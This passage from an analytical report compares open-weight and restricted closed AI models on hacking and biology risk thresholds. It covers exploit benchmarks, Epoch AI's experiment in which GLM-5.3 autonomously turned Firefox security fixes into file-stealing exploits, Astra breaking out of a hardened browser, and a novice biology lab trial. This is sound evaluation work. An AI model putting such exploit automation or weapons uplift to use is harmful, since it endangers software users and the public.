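| Closed model | How its developer treated it | First open-weight model to match it | Where the match holds |
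|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's short tasks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected organisations only | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Exploit development |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Restricted access | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | AISI's simulated company networks |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical | None | – |

CAISI's hacking results broadly support the first match. The match is weaker for long attacks, where GLM-5.2 stalled, and this matters because the first half of OpenAI's definition is about whole operations. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro have since completed long attacks, though only on undefended networks.

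OpenAI's High level covers a wide range of skill, since OpenAI also placed GPT-5.6 Sol at that level. The best open-weight models are probably more capable than the weakest closed model that OpenAI has treated as High, but ExploitBench results suggest they are well below the strongest.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, describe GLM-5.3 as strong at the same work. In *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, Abdullahi (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

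This match probably doesn't extend to hacking in general, because GLM-5.3 is level with older closed models on Epoch AI's broader index. Kimi K3.1 Pro's match with Mythos 5 is likewise limited to network attacks. So two open-weight models have each matched a restricted model on one kind of hacking.

How widely Anthropic releases a model depends partly on how well its safeguards work, so a restricted release doesn't mark a fixed level of capability. Access to Mythos 5 is restricted, but Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable 5, with more safeguards. Test scores don't measure how well safeguards work, even when an open model's score matches a closed model's.

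No open-weight model has come close to Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, about twice GLM-5.3's score. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of ExploitBench's vulnerabilities in training, so it also tested the model on 20 newer ones. Astra again ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

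### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on current, widely used software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 in computing each. When someone using one of those versions opened a web page the model had made, the page could read files on their computer and send them to the attacker.

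The model worked without human input and had up to 48 hours per version; its fastest success took 12 hours. It started from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Mozilla now updates Firefox every week. If a fix is public for a full week before users get it, an attacker who needs two days to develop an attack would have about five days left to use it.

This experiment is better evidence that an open-weight model has reached High than any matched score. The second half of OpenAI's definition of High for hacking covers automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A flaw in the then-current version of a browser with 200 million users is a clear example, and GLM-5.3 repeatedly found and exploited such flaws.

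Several things make the result less alarming than the price suggests:

- The $1,000 covers only the final attack on each version. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including early tests and building a realistic offline copy of the environment. A first-time attacker would have to do some of that work too.
- The six successes were not independent. All the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on one previously unknown flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so later versions should be harder to attack in this way.
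- Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on those as well. Ament and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

The Chrome failure is also a reason to place GLM-5.3 below Critical. Exploiting an unknown flaw in one browser is a step towards meeting the definition of Critical, which requires such attacks on many hardened systems.

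The experiment doesn't measure the gap between open and closed models, because Epoch AI reports no results for a closed model on the same task. It also doesn't show how much damage open-weight models will do, because a real attacker would still have to lure people to the page and avoid detection, and defenders can use the same model to find flaws first. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, expect attacks of this kind to increase, and point out that phones and router software also receive fixes after a delay.

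On October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Interconnects reported that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. That counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence about smaller or hidden harm, because victims seldom know which model an attacker used, and people who run the weights privately leave no records with a provider.

### Matching open models on biology

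GLM-5.2 came out 11 months after ChatGPT Agent and almost 13 months after Claude Opus 4. It would have to trail the frontier by about a year to be worse at biology than both, but evaluators have measured a gap of only three to eight months in general skill. SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 also suggests that it has passed the closed models of mid-2025, although that finding covered biology and hacking together.

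Open-weight models seem to trail Opus 4 on SecureBio's tests. Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on two of them, and GPT-5.5 beat every open-weight model tested by April 2026. But Opus 4 refused most of the pathogen questions, so its score on those is unreliable.

OpenAI also put a biology filter on GPT-5.5, even though the model scored below Opus 4. A closed developer may therefore require safeguards before releasing a model that does worse than Opus 4 on these tests.

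OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below High was reasonable in August 2025, but it doesn't apply to the stronger open-weight models of 2026. Nobody has published results from running OpenAI's full procedure on any of them.

There is no separate safeguard decision for chemistry to compare open models against. OpenAI has one threshold for biological and chemical skill and uses biology tests to judge both, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. DeepSeek V4-Pro nearly tied with GPT-5.5 on hazardous chemistry questions, which shows that the two have similar knowledge but not whether DeepSeek V4-Pro would reach a chemistry threshold.

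The evidence is even less informative about the higher biology thresholds, which concern novel weapons and help for experts. Question sets such as SecureBio's don't test whether a model could complete a long research project to develop a new weapon.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public trial of whether language models help novices in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, and without being taught the methods, participants worked on five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

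| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no statistically significant difference to the main result or to any single task. The advantage in growing cells was close to significant overall, and was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis they added afterwards, and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

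So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would miss, almost two times in three, a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The results still make a very large effect on an average novice unlikely.

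Participants could use Claude Opus 4 with its safety filters switched off. Anthropic had added extra safeguards to that model a month before the trial began, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training make weapons. The trial found no significant gain from access to it and other leading models, so a model can trigger added safeguards without producing a clear benefit in the laboratory. Anthropic's precaution could still have been sensible even if the danger turns out to be small, because a few successes among many attempts could be catastrophic. An open-weight model that matches Opus 4 has reached the level at which Anthropic added safeguards, but whether it would help a novice make a weapon remains uncertain.

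No one in the trial used an open-weight model such as DeepSeek or Kimi, because the organisers allowed models from only three closed developers. If today's open-weight models are about as good at biology as the closed models of mid-2025, the trial's results give a reasonable first estimate of how much an open-weight model would help a similar novice. Today's open-weight models may be better at biology than those closed models were, and they may now come with better tools.

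A stronger model would not necessarily help novices much more, though. Participants often struggled to get correct answers on the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Those who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Participants therefore probably struggled partly because they lacked practical skills and did not know what to ask. The trial did not include people with more training, who might have fewer of these problems. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.
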